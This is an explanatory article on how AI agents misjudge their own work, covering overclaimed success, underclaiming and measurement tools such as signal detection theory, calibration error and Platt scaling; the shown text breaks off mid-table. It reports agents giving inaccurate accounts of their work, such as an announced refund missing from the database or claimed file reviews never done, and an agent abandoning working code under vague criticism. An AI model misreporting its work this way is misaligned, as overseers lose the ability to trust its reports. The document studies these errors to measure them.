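# How AI agents misjudge their own work: overclaimed success and excessive self-blame

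## What it means for an agent to grade its own work

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor, a command line or a database. When it stops, it usually writes a short self-report on how the work went. These reports are often wrong. Agents claim to have finished tasks that they failed or left half done. They also make what looks like the opposite mistake, retracting correct work or apologising excessively for a small slip. A poor ability to judge one's own performance could explain both mistakes, but that idea needs testing, and there are other possible explanations.

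Take an airline customer who wants a booking changed and some money back. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the case of an agent that announced an updated reservation and a $686 refund to the customer's card, when the database had no record of it. Now suppose that the agent had done the job properly. The refund is in the database, the customer writes back "I don't think that went through", and the agent apologises, says that it failed to issue the refund and offers to start again. The work was fine and the report is now wrong. (If the agent does start again, the airline may well pay twice.)

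The disowned refund is an invented example, but there are real cases involving coding agents. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, describes an agent running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash that had to add cookie handling to a software library. Its code passed all 153 tests. A simulated user then complained that the cookie handling "doesn't seem right" and told the agent to redo it, without naming anything that failed. The agent apologised and rewrote the file, and the new version failed three of the tests.

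### Outcome and report

Judging whether a self-report is wrong requires a record of what the agent did and an independent check of the outcome. The record, called the trajectory, contains all the agent's steps, tool calls and messages on one task. The check, called ground truth, does not depend on what the agent says. For code, it is usually a set of tests that the agent never saw. For the customer-service tasks that Advani studied, a program compares the final state of the database with the state that the task required.

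Crossing the outcome with the report gives four cases.

| | Agent reports success | Agent reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Task succeeded** | True success | Underclaiming |
| **Task failed** | False success | Honest failure |

Most benchmarks score only the outcome. An agent that admits it cannot process a refund and passes the customer to a person gets the same zero as an agent that falsely claims to have issued the refund, even though the honest agent's customer knows to keep asking.

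An agent can complete a task and still fail to report it correctly. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) placed agents in simulated houses with only a camera view and no signal that any action had worked. Each agent had to end with a report, which a program checked against the true state of the house. Two of the models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal in almost the same share of episodes, 40.4% and 39.9%. But Doubao both reached the goal and reported correctly in 37.1% of episodes, compared with 17.4% for InternVL, which often ran out of steps without reporting anything. The table has no cell for cases like this, where an agent might switch on the lamp as instructed and then keep wandering about the house.

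Other cases fit the table badly too. Advani set aside about a fifth of the failed customer-service runs as ambiguous because the closing message both claimed success and admitted failure, or did neither. The classification can also depend on when the work is checked. *Termination Lag* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that agents commonly keep working after producing a correct fix, and that in 1–8% of the runs that reach a correct fix, they then break it and end with a wrong one. Ground truth is normally based only on the end state, so such a run counts as a failure, and as a false success if the closing message claims success, even though the agent had a correct fix earlier.

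A self-report also has to allow for both success and failure. In AppWorld, a set of simulated tasks in everyday apps such as email and shopping, agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field. Two of the four agent designs in Advani's data wrote "success" every time they finished, regardless of what had happened. Advani reasonably left them out, since a field that always has the same value contains no assessment.

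### What a self-report can be about

The refund message was a claim about an outcome. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes another such claim, from a real conversation between a developer and a coding agent. The developer's program kept failing because some database tables did not exist. The agent added code to create them and wrote that the tables would now be there in time. The developer restarted the program and got the same errors. Only then did the agent look again and find that its edit had no effect. Its routine threw away every database command because each chunk of commands began with a comment.

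An agent's claim that it "read every file" is about its actions, so it can be checked against the trajectory. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents sets of files to review, all small enough for the models to take in, and compared each agent's account of its review with its tool calls. They counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results, a standard that favors the agent. An agent overclaims, in their sense, when its final response reports work that its own record contradicts. The test does not depend on whether the agent meant to mislead or whether its review was any good.

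A self-report can also be a probability. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate the chance that a coding task would succeed. They asked at several points, each time using a separate agent built on the same model as the agent doing the work. In their opening example, the fix failed. The agents had estimated a 72% chance of success before any code existed, 78% partway through and 92% once the fix was complete. An agent told to look for bugs still estimated 85%.

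That failure does not prove that 92% was wrong, since a 92% chance of success leaves an 8% chance of failure. Judging an agent's probabilities takes many tasks. They are calibrated if, for example, the agent succeeds on about 90% of the tasks to which it gave about a 90% chance. Calibration does not apply to a flat claim such as "the bug is fixed", which a single test can refute.

An agent can be right about one of these things and wrong about another. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a shared repository and reported "Done". It had completed all of those steps, but it pushed the changes to the wrong branch, so the pull request (the proposed change that the user wanted updated) never received them. In another case, the agent correctly created four new to-do files but reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14, when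 it was 10. Overclaiming therefore includes more than false success, because an agent can succeed at a task and still report more work, or more checking, than it did.

### What counts as self-blame

People use "self-blame" for at least four kinds of behaviour in agents, and they do not all bear on self-assessment in the same way.

The least noticeable kind of misjudgment is low confidence in correct work. Kaddour and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate the chance of success for runs that were three-quarters complete. Its estimates averaged 17%, but 27% of the tasks succeeded. It gave similarly low estimates to runs that would succeed and runs that would fail. As with the 92%, one low estimate for correct work proves little, and the error shows only in the pattern across tasks.

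Withdrawing a correct answer under challenge is more visible. Bui calls it a false reversal when mistaken criticism leads an agent to break something that worked. An agent that apologises and edits the file but leaves it working has not made a false reversal. Some changes of mind are also correct. Bui uses Bayes' rule to set out the problem. The odds that the work is right after a complaint equal the odds based on earlier checks, multiplied by the probability of the complaint if the work is right divided by its probability if the work is wrong. Suppose an agent is 95% sure of its code, or 19 to 1, and vague complaints are twice as common when code is broken as when it works. The complaint should halve the odds to 9.5 to 1, or about 90%. To bring the agent below 50%, the complaint would have to be more than nineteen times as common with broken code. "Redo it", with no failing case attached,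 is very unlikely to be that informative.

An agent may also admit to a fault that did not occur. In *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors for language models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed to each of four traits, including inventing citations and promoting itself, in 7 or 8 of 40 questions, although it had not been trained to have any of them. Two Qwen models confessed at most once in 40. Some of these confessions may be true, since a model can invent citations without being trained to. The questions were also about the model's general character, so there was no trajectory to check the answers against. By contrast, an agent's apology for deleting a file can be checked against the record of its commands.

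An agent can also describe a real fault in disproportionate language. For example, it might misspell a variable name, find and fix the mistake, and then write that it is ashamed and has let the user down completely.

This last behaviour is the only one that is not plainly an error of assessment. Low confidence, a withdrawn answer and a false admission each state or imply something that a check can contradict, for example by showing that the code works, the answer was right or the file is still there. An agent that sounds too ashamed has found a real fault and may have judged its size correctly, and no hidden test establishes how sorry it should sound about a misspelled variable. The exception is an apology that makes a factual claim. "I have ruined the whole project" can be checked, and if the project is fine, it is a false admission. Apart from such claims, the excess is a matter of tone,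 and an agent with excellent judgement can still get the tone wrong.

### Why the final message matters

People increasingly don't read agents' trajectories, which makes a wrong self-report more than a nuisance. Yang and colleagues point out that developers now hand over a task, leave, and come back to a report, which is often the only account they read before accepting the work. Agents that continue a long job from an earlier session also depend on such records, so a false claim can carry over into later work without anyone having checked it.

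Habit also leads users to check less. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a study by the AI company Anthropic of millions of interactions, in which experienced users of its coding agent moved towards approving actions automatically instead of checking each one. The same users interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual, so they had not stopped supervising. But a smooth closing message makes it harder to notice that something looks unusual.

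Reading the full record is also unpleasant. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes three user studies of this kind of checking. People found plain logs of an agent's actions cumbersome to verify, and an interface designed for finding errors improved their confidence more than their accuracy. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) compared reviewing an agent's code to reading somebody else's handwriting, and some felt they had to review all of it again after every correction because the agent might have changed other things.

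Users also can't count on the worst problems being obvious. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) gave 73 experienced users descriptions of ways agents let people down, including misstating what they had done. The failures that participants rated most severe were also the ones they thought were hardest to notice. The study collected opinions about scenarios and did not measure which failures participants would have caught.

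A false report makes extra work for the user even when the user catches it. In the cases that Yang and colleagues could follow after a user objected, sorting out the problem took 4.3 further user messages on average. Those cases include only false reports that users caught, so they don't show how much harm the uncaught ones did. Underclaiming also does harm, as with the rewritten cookie code. An agent that doubts everything also teaches its users to ignore its doubts, including the valid ones.

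### Three explanations

The proposed explanations for these misjudgments all refer to how models learn. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Post-training is all later training, and it turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, something scores them, and training shifts the model towards outputs that score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores reflect what people prefer, and they usually come from another model trained to predict people's ratings. For agents, the score can also come from an automatic check, such as whether the tests pass.

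One explanation is that an agent forms a single faulty estimate of how well its work went, overclaiming when the estimate is too high and blaming itself excessively when it is too low. Another is that agents report whatever post-training rewarded, even when they have the information to judge their work correctly. They claim success where graders favoured such claims and back down where users liked agreement. A third is that self-blame is largely a way of speaking that models learned in training, with little connection to any assessment of the work.

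## Measuring self-grading in both directions

An agent can avoid every false success by always reporting failure, or every underclaim by always reporting success, without judging its work at all. A fair measure of self-grading therefore has to count both errors. It also has to measure how well the agent tells good work from bad separately from how much evidence it needs before it claims success.

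Suppose that Agent A attempts 100 tasks, of which 35 succeed and 65 fail. It reports success on 30 of the successes and on 45 of the failures. Three rates describe those reports:

- Overclaim rate = failures reported as successes ÷ all failures = 45/65 = 69%
- Underclaim rate = successes reported as failures ÷ all successes = 5/35 = 14%
- Reliability of a success claim = true success claims ÷ all success claims = 30/75 = 40%

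Suppose the agent's owner tells it to report success only when it is very sure. The work and the 35 successes stay the same, but the reports change.

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Successes reported as successes | 30 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| Failures reported as successes | 45 of 65 | 23 of 65 |
| Overclaim rate | 69% | 35% |
| Underclaim rate | 14% | 43% |
| Reliability of a success claim | 40% | 47% |

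The overclaim rate roughly halved, but it doesn't count the successes that the agent wrongly reports as failures, which rose from 5 to 15. The total number of correct reports, whether of success or failure, is also a poor measure. It rises from 50 to 62, but an agent that reported failure on all 100 tasks would score 65.

### Discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory can separate the two parts. Each finished task leaves the agent with some evidence about whether the work succeeded, such as a passing test or an unresolved error message. Evidence of success tends to be stronger when the work did succeed, but the ranges for successes and failures overlap. A graph would show two bell curves along an axis of evidence strength, with the curve for successes a little to the right. The reporting threshold is a vertical line, and the agent claims success whenever the evidence falls to the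 right of it.

Let H be the share of successes that the agent reports as successes (100% minus the underclaim rate), and let F be the overclaim rate. The function z turns a proportion into a distance along a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first quantity, d′ or sensitivity, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, and measures how well the agent tells its successes from its failures. The second, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A negative c means the threshold is lenient.

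With the lenient threshold, Agent A's d′ is 1.0676 − 0.5024 = 0.565. With the strict one, it is 0.1800 − (−0.3750) = 0.555, while c moves from −0.79 to +0.10. The owner's instruction changed how readily the agent claims success but barely affected its ability to tell success from failure.

With a d′ that low, Agent A makes many errors at any threshold. To get its overclaim rate down to 10%, it would have to report about 76% of its successes as failures. Another agent, Agent B, reports success on 31 of its 35 successes and 12 of its 65 failures. It makes 43 success claims, the same number as Agent A under the strict threshold, but 31 of them are true instead of 20. Agent B has a d′ of 2.1, and its overclaim rate of 18% and underclaim rate of 11% are both lower than Agent A's at either setting.

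This gives a precise meaning to the idea that overclaiming and underclaiming are failures of a single skill, discrimination. An agent that discriminates poorly will make many errors wherever its threshold sits, and the threshold determines which kind it mostly makes. An agent that overclaims and one that underclaims could discriminate equally well, with the same d′. Training that improves discrimination should make it possible to lower both error rates together. If training lowers one and raises the other, it may only have moved the threshold.

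We can't tell from yes-or-no reports why an agent's threshold for claiming success is high or low. An agent that overestimates all its work by the same amount could give the same reports as one that estimates correctly but claims success on weak evidence.

The right threshold also depends on the job. If a false success does three times as much harm as an underclaim, an agent with accurate probabilities should claim success only when the probability is above 75%. If an underclaim does three times as much harm as a false success, the threshold falls to 25%. Current models adjust to such stakes, at least on simple questions. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave three models two-way choices, such as whether a sentence was positive or negative, and sometimes added that one of the answers carried a high risk. All three models shifted c in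 the direction appropriate to the warning.

### When the report is a probability

Many evaluations ask for a probability instead of a yes or no. Suppose that Agent A's reports came from stated confidence as follows.

| Stated confidence | Tasks | Succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43 | 20 | 47% |
| 70% | 32 | 10 | 31% |
| 40% | 25 | 5 | 20% |

Claiming success whenever confidence is above 50% produces the lenient reports, and a cut-off of 80% produces the strict ones.

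Signed bias is mean confidence minus the success rate. For Agent A that is 71% − 35%, or +36 points. A negative value means underconfidence, like the −10 points that Kaddour and colleagues found for Claude Opus 4.5 on partly finished work. Opposite errors cancel in the average, so an agent that is far too confident when it fails and far too unsure when it succeeds can have a bias of zero.

Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents some of that cancelling. It sorts the tasks into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and success rate in each group, drops the sign, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Studies often use ten groups of equal width. Agent A's ECE is 0.187 + 0.124 + 0.050 = 0.361, which equals its signed bias only because the agent is overconfident in every group. Since ECE has no sign, a very underconfident agent could get the same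 0.361.

The Brier score is the mean of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better. If a task's true chance of success is p and the agent states a confidence of c, the expected penalty is (c − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on c, so the agent minimizes its expected penalty by stating p. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) uses this property to build a training reward.

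Agent A's Brier score of 0.355 consists of 0.139 for poor calibration plus 0.228 for the unpredictability of the tasks, minus 0.012 for how well the agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. That last term barely lowers the score, which the total alone doesn't show.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the sorting directly. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random sorting scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Agent A scores 0.63. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, not their level. Servajean and Servajean give the extreme case of someone who states 100% confidence for every correct answer and 99% for every wrong one. That person's AUROC is 1, but anyone who took the 99% literally would be badly misled.

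The opposite case is an agent that states 35% for every task and succeeds on exactly 35% of them. Its signed bias and ECE are both zero, but its reports are useless for deciding which 35 to accept. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) makes the same point with two hypothetical models. One always states 90% and is right 90% of the time. The other is right 80% of the time, and states 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. The first model has the better ECE (0 versus 0.16), but only the second helps a user decide which answers to check.

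AUROC can also overstate how well an agent judges its own work. If a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, an agent can score well just by being more confident on the easy ones. That difference in confidence helps a manager decide which tasks to delegate, but it doesn't help a user judge whether a particular attempt worked. Hathidara therefore also computes AUROC within tasks, comparing successful attempts only with failed attempts at the same task.

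The same study, in which agents stated their confidence at every step, shows how much factors other than self-assessment can contribute to a pooled score. A predictor that used only the step number and output length reached AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80 in three simulated environments. In two of them, it matched or beat the stated confidence of agents trained to predict their outcomes.

### What recalibration repairs

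If the trouble is only the level of confidence, somebody else can fix it afterwards. Platt scaling takes a set of tasks with known outcomes and fits two numbers, a and b, in the formula

new confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b))

where x is the agent's stated confidence converted to log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. For Agent A the fit gives a ≈ 0.48 and b ≈ −1.19. A stated 90% becomes 47%, 70% becomes 31% and 40% becomes 20%, which are almost exactly the success rates of the three groups.

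| | Agent A | Always states 35% | Agent A after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed bias | +36 points | 0 | about 0 |
| ECE | 0.36 | 0 | about 0 |
| Brier score | 0.355 | 0.228 | 0.216 |
| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The formula changes the values but not their order (as long as a is positive), so AUROC stays at 0.63. Calibration has gone from terrible to nearly perfect, but the agent is no better at picking out its failures. Its Brier score is now only slightly better than that of the agent that always says 35%. Before the correction, Agent A's Brier score was much worse than that of the 35% agent, which can't tell its successes from its failures at all, and this is a good reason not to rank agents on Brier score alone.

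A very low expected calibration error (ECE) is weak evidence of good self-assessment. Kaddour and colleagues reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE to 0.01 with Platt scaling, compared with 0.30 when they prompted the agent to look for bugs, but neither method made it better at telling its successes from its failures.

Recalibration can also replace overclaiming with underclaiming. After Platt scaling, Agent A never states a confidence above 47%. If it still claims success only above 50%, it will claim none of its 35 successes. Its owner would have to lower the cut-off as well, and lowering it to 25% would bring back the original 75 claims, 45 of them false.

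### Signal detection applied to language models

Most work applying signal detection theory to language models uses short questions because the answers are easy to mark. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three small open models on factual questions and used the probability each model assigned to its own wording as its confidence. Mistral-7B had a worse expected calibration error than Llama-3-8B-Instruct (0.112 against 0.089) but higher sensitivity (1.97 against 1.39). Mistral seemed to be better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but to have a laxer threshold.

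That comparison did not hold up. Cacioli later found that the automatic marking had often rejected correct answers when they sat inside a longer sentence, which hurt some models much more than others. With corrected marks, Llama scored higher, 1.35 to 1.12. The theory is still sound, but errors in the ground truth carry over into d′. Coding benchmarks can have the same problem: if a hidden test rejects a valid fix, an accurate claim of success looks false.

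The sensitivities in that comparison are a variant of d′. Ordinary d′ assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, and if they aren't, it drifts as the threshold moves, even when discrimination hasn't changed. The variant corrects for this:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

Here s is the width of the failure curve divided by the width of the success curve. Estimating s requires at least two thresholds, or graded confidence. Agent A's two settings give s = 1.01, so plain d′ works for it. Cacioli's corrected values for four models on trivia questions range from 0.78 to 1.18.

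Agents of different ability are also hard to compare, because an agent that finds a task easier has more information to use when it grades the result. Servajean and Servajean account for this with meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need on the original task to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the agent's actual d′ on that task shows how much of the available information the ratings reflect, and a ratio of 1 means all of it. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 all had ratios between 0.5 and 1 on three kinds of two-way choice.

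How an evaluator asks for confidence affects such results. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) applies meta-d′ to different confidence scales. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), reports that models rating themselves from 0 to 100 use just three values for over 75% of their answers, and that a scale from 0 to 20 gives better results.

Meta-d′ is of little use for most agent work because it needs a task with two possible answers, and fixing a bug isn't such a task. Cacioli shows that treating open-ended questions as if they had two possible answers pushes the ratio towards 1 whatever the model does. An earlier version of that paper made this mistake, and the survey still cites that version's results.

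Cacioli's replacement is the share of uncertainty about correctness that the confidence values remove. The measure comes from information theory and works for any task with a right-or-wrong outcome. The share is about 4% for Agent A and zero for the agent that always states 35% confidence. The four models that Cacioli tested on trivia questions scored between 15% and 30%.

### Three denominators

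Under the lenient threshold, Agent A produced 45 false successes, or 45% of all its runs, 69% of its failures and 60% of its success claims. Papers use names like "overclaiming" for all three rates, but they change differently when the tasks get easier. The table below keeps Agent A's H and F fixed and changes only how many tasks succeed.

| False successes as a share of | 35 of 100 tasks succeed | 80 of 100 tasks succeed |
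|---|---|---|
| All runs | 45% | 14% |
| Failures | 69% | 69% |
| Success claims | 60% | 17% |

Let p be the share of tasks that succeed, H the share of successes the agent reports as successes, and F the share of failures it reports as successes. The probability that a success claim is correct is then pH / (pH + (1 − p)F). This probability rises with p, so an agent that judges its own work poorly can still look reliable on an easy benchmark.

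In *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), an agent operating a desktop computer fully solved 290 of 361 tasks. It claimed success after 64 of its 71 failures (90%), yet 267 of its 331 success claims (80.7%) were true. Since it solved 80.3% of all tasks, a success claim gave the user almost no information. A much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, solved 32.1% of the same tasks, and 44.9% of its success claims were true. Its claims were less reliable but more informative, because a task it claimed to have solved was almost 13 points more likely to be a success than its average task.

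When an agent declares every task complete, the share of its declarations that are false equals its failure rate, so that share only measures how difficult the tasks were for the agent. This was nearly the case for four of the six text-based agents in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), which ended 99–100% of their runs by declaring the task complete. Of those runs, 54–85% had failed.

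Changing the denominator can also reverse a ranking. In the file-review tests by Smyth and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 48% of all runs and Claude Fable 5 in 39%. Among incomplete reviews only, the figures were 64% for Sonnet and 74% for Fable. Fable opened every file in 47 of 100 runs and Sonnet in 25, so Fable had fewer incomplete reviews to misreport. A customer choosing between them might reasonably prefer the figure for all runs, but the figure for incomplete reviews better measures how honestly each agent reports unfinished work. That comparison is still imperfect because the agents failed on different runs.

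Other studies count different things. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found overclaiming in 78.1% of 800 research runs. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of 435 reports by coding agents, including reports on work that succeeded. Longer reports have more chances to fail that test because they contain more claims. Comparing the 78% with the 37%, or with Agent A's 69%, therefore doesn't show which agents are more honest.

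### Why failures alone are not enough

Some benchmarks label an agent's report only when the task failed. Advani classified the closing messages of 1,730 failed customer-service runs, but not those of the 8,146 successful runs. This is a sensible way to study false success, but it cannot detect underclaiming, so an agent that reported failure after every run would get a perfect score.

A failure-only benchmark would show Agent A's overclaim rate falling from 69% to 35% but not its underclaim rate rising from 14% to 43%. A developer who trained against it could believe that the agent had learned to judge its work when it had only become more reluctant to claim success. Similarly, Smyth and colleagues put all 366 runs that opened every file into one category, whatever the report said, so their labels would not identify an agent that read everything and then falsely reported skipping half.

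*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts both false claims of success and false reports of failure. Its agents write code to control a simulated two-armed robot, and they can end an attempt by stating whether it succeeded. A hidden program checks the result, and the agent doesn't see its verdict. The table gives the counts for three combinations of a model and its harness, the software that runs the model and its tools.

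| | GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5, reference harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded, claimed success | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Succeeded, claimed failure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Succeeded, no claim | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Failed, claimed success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Failed, claimed failure | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Failed, no claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |

Counting failures where the agent made no claim can distort comparisons of overclaiming. Opus 5 overclaimed in 34% of all its failures with the reference harness and 27% with Claude Code. Among failures where it made a claim, it overclaimed in 13 of 27 and 11 of 23 respectively, or 48% with each harness. The overall rate was lower with Claude Code only because Opus 5 more often hit a time or tool-use limit there before making any claim.

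None of the 37 successes was underclaimed, but with so few runs the true rate could still be as high as about 8%. The zero count also makes z(H) infinite, so anyone computing d′ has to adjust the counts first, usually by adding half a run to each cell.

### The minimum to publish

A two-sided evaluation should publish at least those six counts for every agent. They are enough to calculate the overclaim and underclaim rates, with and without the silent runs, and a rough d′. The evaluation should always report the reliability of a success claim next to the share of tasks that succeeded, because a figure like the 80.7% in *CURA* looks reassuring without that share.

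If the agent states probabilities, the evaluation should also report its mean confidence on successes and on failures separately, along with the Brier score and AUROC. Agent A's means of 77% on successes and 68% on failures are enough to show that it is far too confident and barely separates good work from bad. If agents attempt each task several times, the evaluation should include AUROC within tasks too.

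These numbers cover only claims about the outcome. To catch an invented test run, an evaluation has to check individual claims against the trajectory, as Yang and colleagues did, and to do so for successful tasks as well as failed ones.

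## The view that both errors come from one faulty estimate

Counting both errors doesn't explain why agents make them. If a single faulty estimate causes both, the agent uses it first to decide whether to announce success, and again to decide whether to back down when a user complains.

An estimate that changes too little with the agent's actual chance of success can cause both errors, even if it has no general lean toward confidence or doubt. Suppose an agent succeeds at 95% of its easy tasks and 30% of its hard ones, but estimates its chances at 80% and 60%. It is 15 points underconfident on the easy tasks and 30 points overconfident on the hard ones. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that language models, much like people, were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones.

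Models may also learn too little from doing a task. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which people and four language models answered trivia questions, predicted football results and identified drawings. Both tended to be overconfident beforehand. When the researchers asked afterwards how well they had done, only the people adjusted their estimates. An agent with that weakness would judge its work mostly by how well it generally expects to do, so it would be too generous when a task had gone badly and too harsh when it had gone unusually well.

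Liu and colleagues compare agents to students. Students who overestimate themselves prepare too little, and those who underestimate themselves may spend their effort in the wrong places. Psychologists study both errors as part of metacognition, the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking, and both groups can improve with training or experience. If agents are similar, one remedy could reduce both errors. But it is not yet known whether models have a general metacognitive skill or separate skills for separate tasks.

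### From knowing an answer to finishing a task

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), published before agents were common, Kadavath and colleagues asked models for the probability that they knew an answer. One of their methods, P(True), shows the model a question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is correct. The model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the word "true", so it doesn't have to state a number.

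Those results are from 2022 models, and good calibration was mostly limited to models that had not yet been post-trained. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) applied P(True) to newer models and found the same difference. Llama 3.1 70B had an expected calibration error of 0.03 before post-training and 0.11 in the ordinary chat version.

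For an agent, the question "do I know this?" becomes "will I succeed?" or "did I succeed?", as in Kaddour and colleagues' tests of coding agents. These questions are harder to answer because no single word in the agent's output stands for the whole result. The agent has to combine its initial expectation with its test results and, if a user complains, with the complaint. It could interpret each piece of evidence correctly and still combine them incorrectly.

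### An experiment with hidden answers

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of combining on a small scale in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked a model which of two figures was the latitude of a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. They then told it that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had answered the same question, and asked for a final choice. The researchers had invented this second model, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer.

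They also varied whether the model could see its own first answer. A language model's only record of an earlier answer in a conversation is the text itself, so replacing the answer with "xx" in the transcript erased that record. Psychologists can't do this with people, who remember what they chose. Showing or hiding the answer, with three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy, gave 36 versions of each question. The main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions in every version.

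The researchers never asked the model how sure it was. They took the raw scores that it gave to options a and b at the moment of answering and converted them into probabilities:

confidence in a = e^(a/τ) / (e^(a/τ) + e^(b/τ))

Here a and b are the raw scores and τ is a constant. The researchers used 40,000 separate questions to find the τ that brought confidence as close as possible to accuracy, which was 3.3. This value lowers a confidence of 99% to 80%. The AUROC was 0.88, so the model's first estimates were a good guide to which of its answers were right.

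### What a disagreement is worth

To judge how the model revised its estimates, Kumaran and colleagues compared it with an ideal observer who applies Bayes' rule. Suppose that the model is 80% sure of option b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks a. Either the model is right and the adviser wrong, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, or the model is wrong and the adviser right, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. So:

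P(b is correct, given that the adviser picked a) = 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 63%

The model should therefore keep its answer but be less sure of it.

| Reaction to the disagreement | New confidence in b | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 80% | b |
| Moves half as far as it should | 72% | b |
| Moves the correct distance | 63% | b |
| Moves 2.58 times as far as it should | 37% | a |

Under-reacting does little damage here, because the model should keep its answer anyway. But if the adviser were right 90% of the time, the model's confidence in b should fall to 31%, and a model that under-reacted would wrongly stay with b.

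Agreement should raise confidence by fewer points than disagreement lowers it. Had the 70% adviser also picked b, the correct confidence would have been 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06) = 90%, a rise of 10 points, compared with the fall of 17 when the adviser disagreed. A model that loses more confidence from criticism than it gains from support may therefore be reasoning correctly, and only a comparison with the Bayesian figure can show whether it overreacts.

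The calculation assumes that the adviser is equally accurate on questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong, but two models with the same training data would probably share some mistakes. If the adviser were right on 80% of the questions the model gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong, its overall accuracy would still be 70%, but after a disagreement the model should be 73% sure of its answer instead of 63%. Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the adviser had learned from the same data, so their benchmark may understate any overreaction.

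### Stubborn and easily swayed

The table gives the average gap between Gemma 3 12B's final confidence in its first answer and the ideal observer's. Positive numbers mean the model was too confident.

| | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0 points | +21 points |
| Adviser agrees | +5 points | +9 points |
| Adviser disagrees | −30 points | +9 points |

The model was almost perfectly calibrated when it received no advice and its first answer was hidden. Showing it that answer added no information about the city, but its confidence rose well above the correct level and it never changed its answer. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a term from research on people, who tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it.

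They then tested more ordinary explanations. To check whether the model was simply copying the visible answer, they gave it an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. It changed 74.5% of the planted wrong answers and 8.8% of its own, so it was still reading the question. To check whether text in the conversation outweighs knowledge from training, they used invented cities, whose latitudes the model could look up in the prompt, and found that the bias was about as strong. Telling the model that the visible answer came from another language model removed the bias. It then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

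The other bias appears when the adviser disagrees. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched 85% of the time, and its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. When the adviser agreed, the ratio was 1.10. Cases where the correct change is tiny can inflate a ratio like this, but they don't inflate the 30-point shortfall in the table. Gemma even switched for an adviser with a stated accuracy of 50%, which is no better than chance on a two-way question. It switched more often than not whenever its initial confidence was below about 77%.

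Gemma still overreacted when it could see its own answer. After subtracting the boost from the visible answer, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma moved about twice as far as it should have. The two biases worked against each other, and their combined effect differed in other models.

| | Boost from seeing own answer | Reaction to disagreement (1 = correct) | Reaction to agreement (1 = correct) | Net error when the model sees its answer and the adviser disagrees |
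|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +21 points | 2.58 | 1.10 | +9 points |
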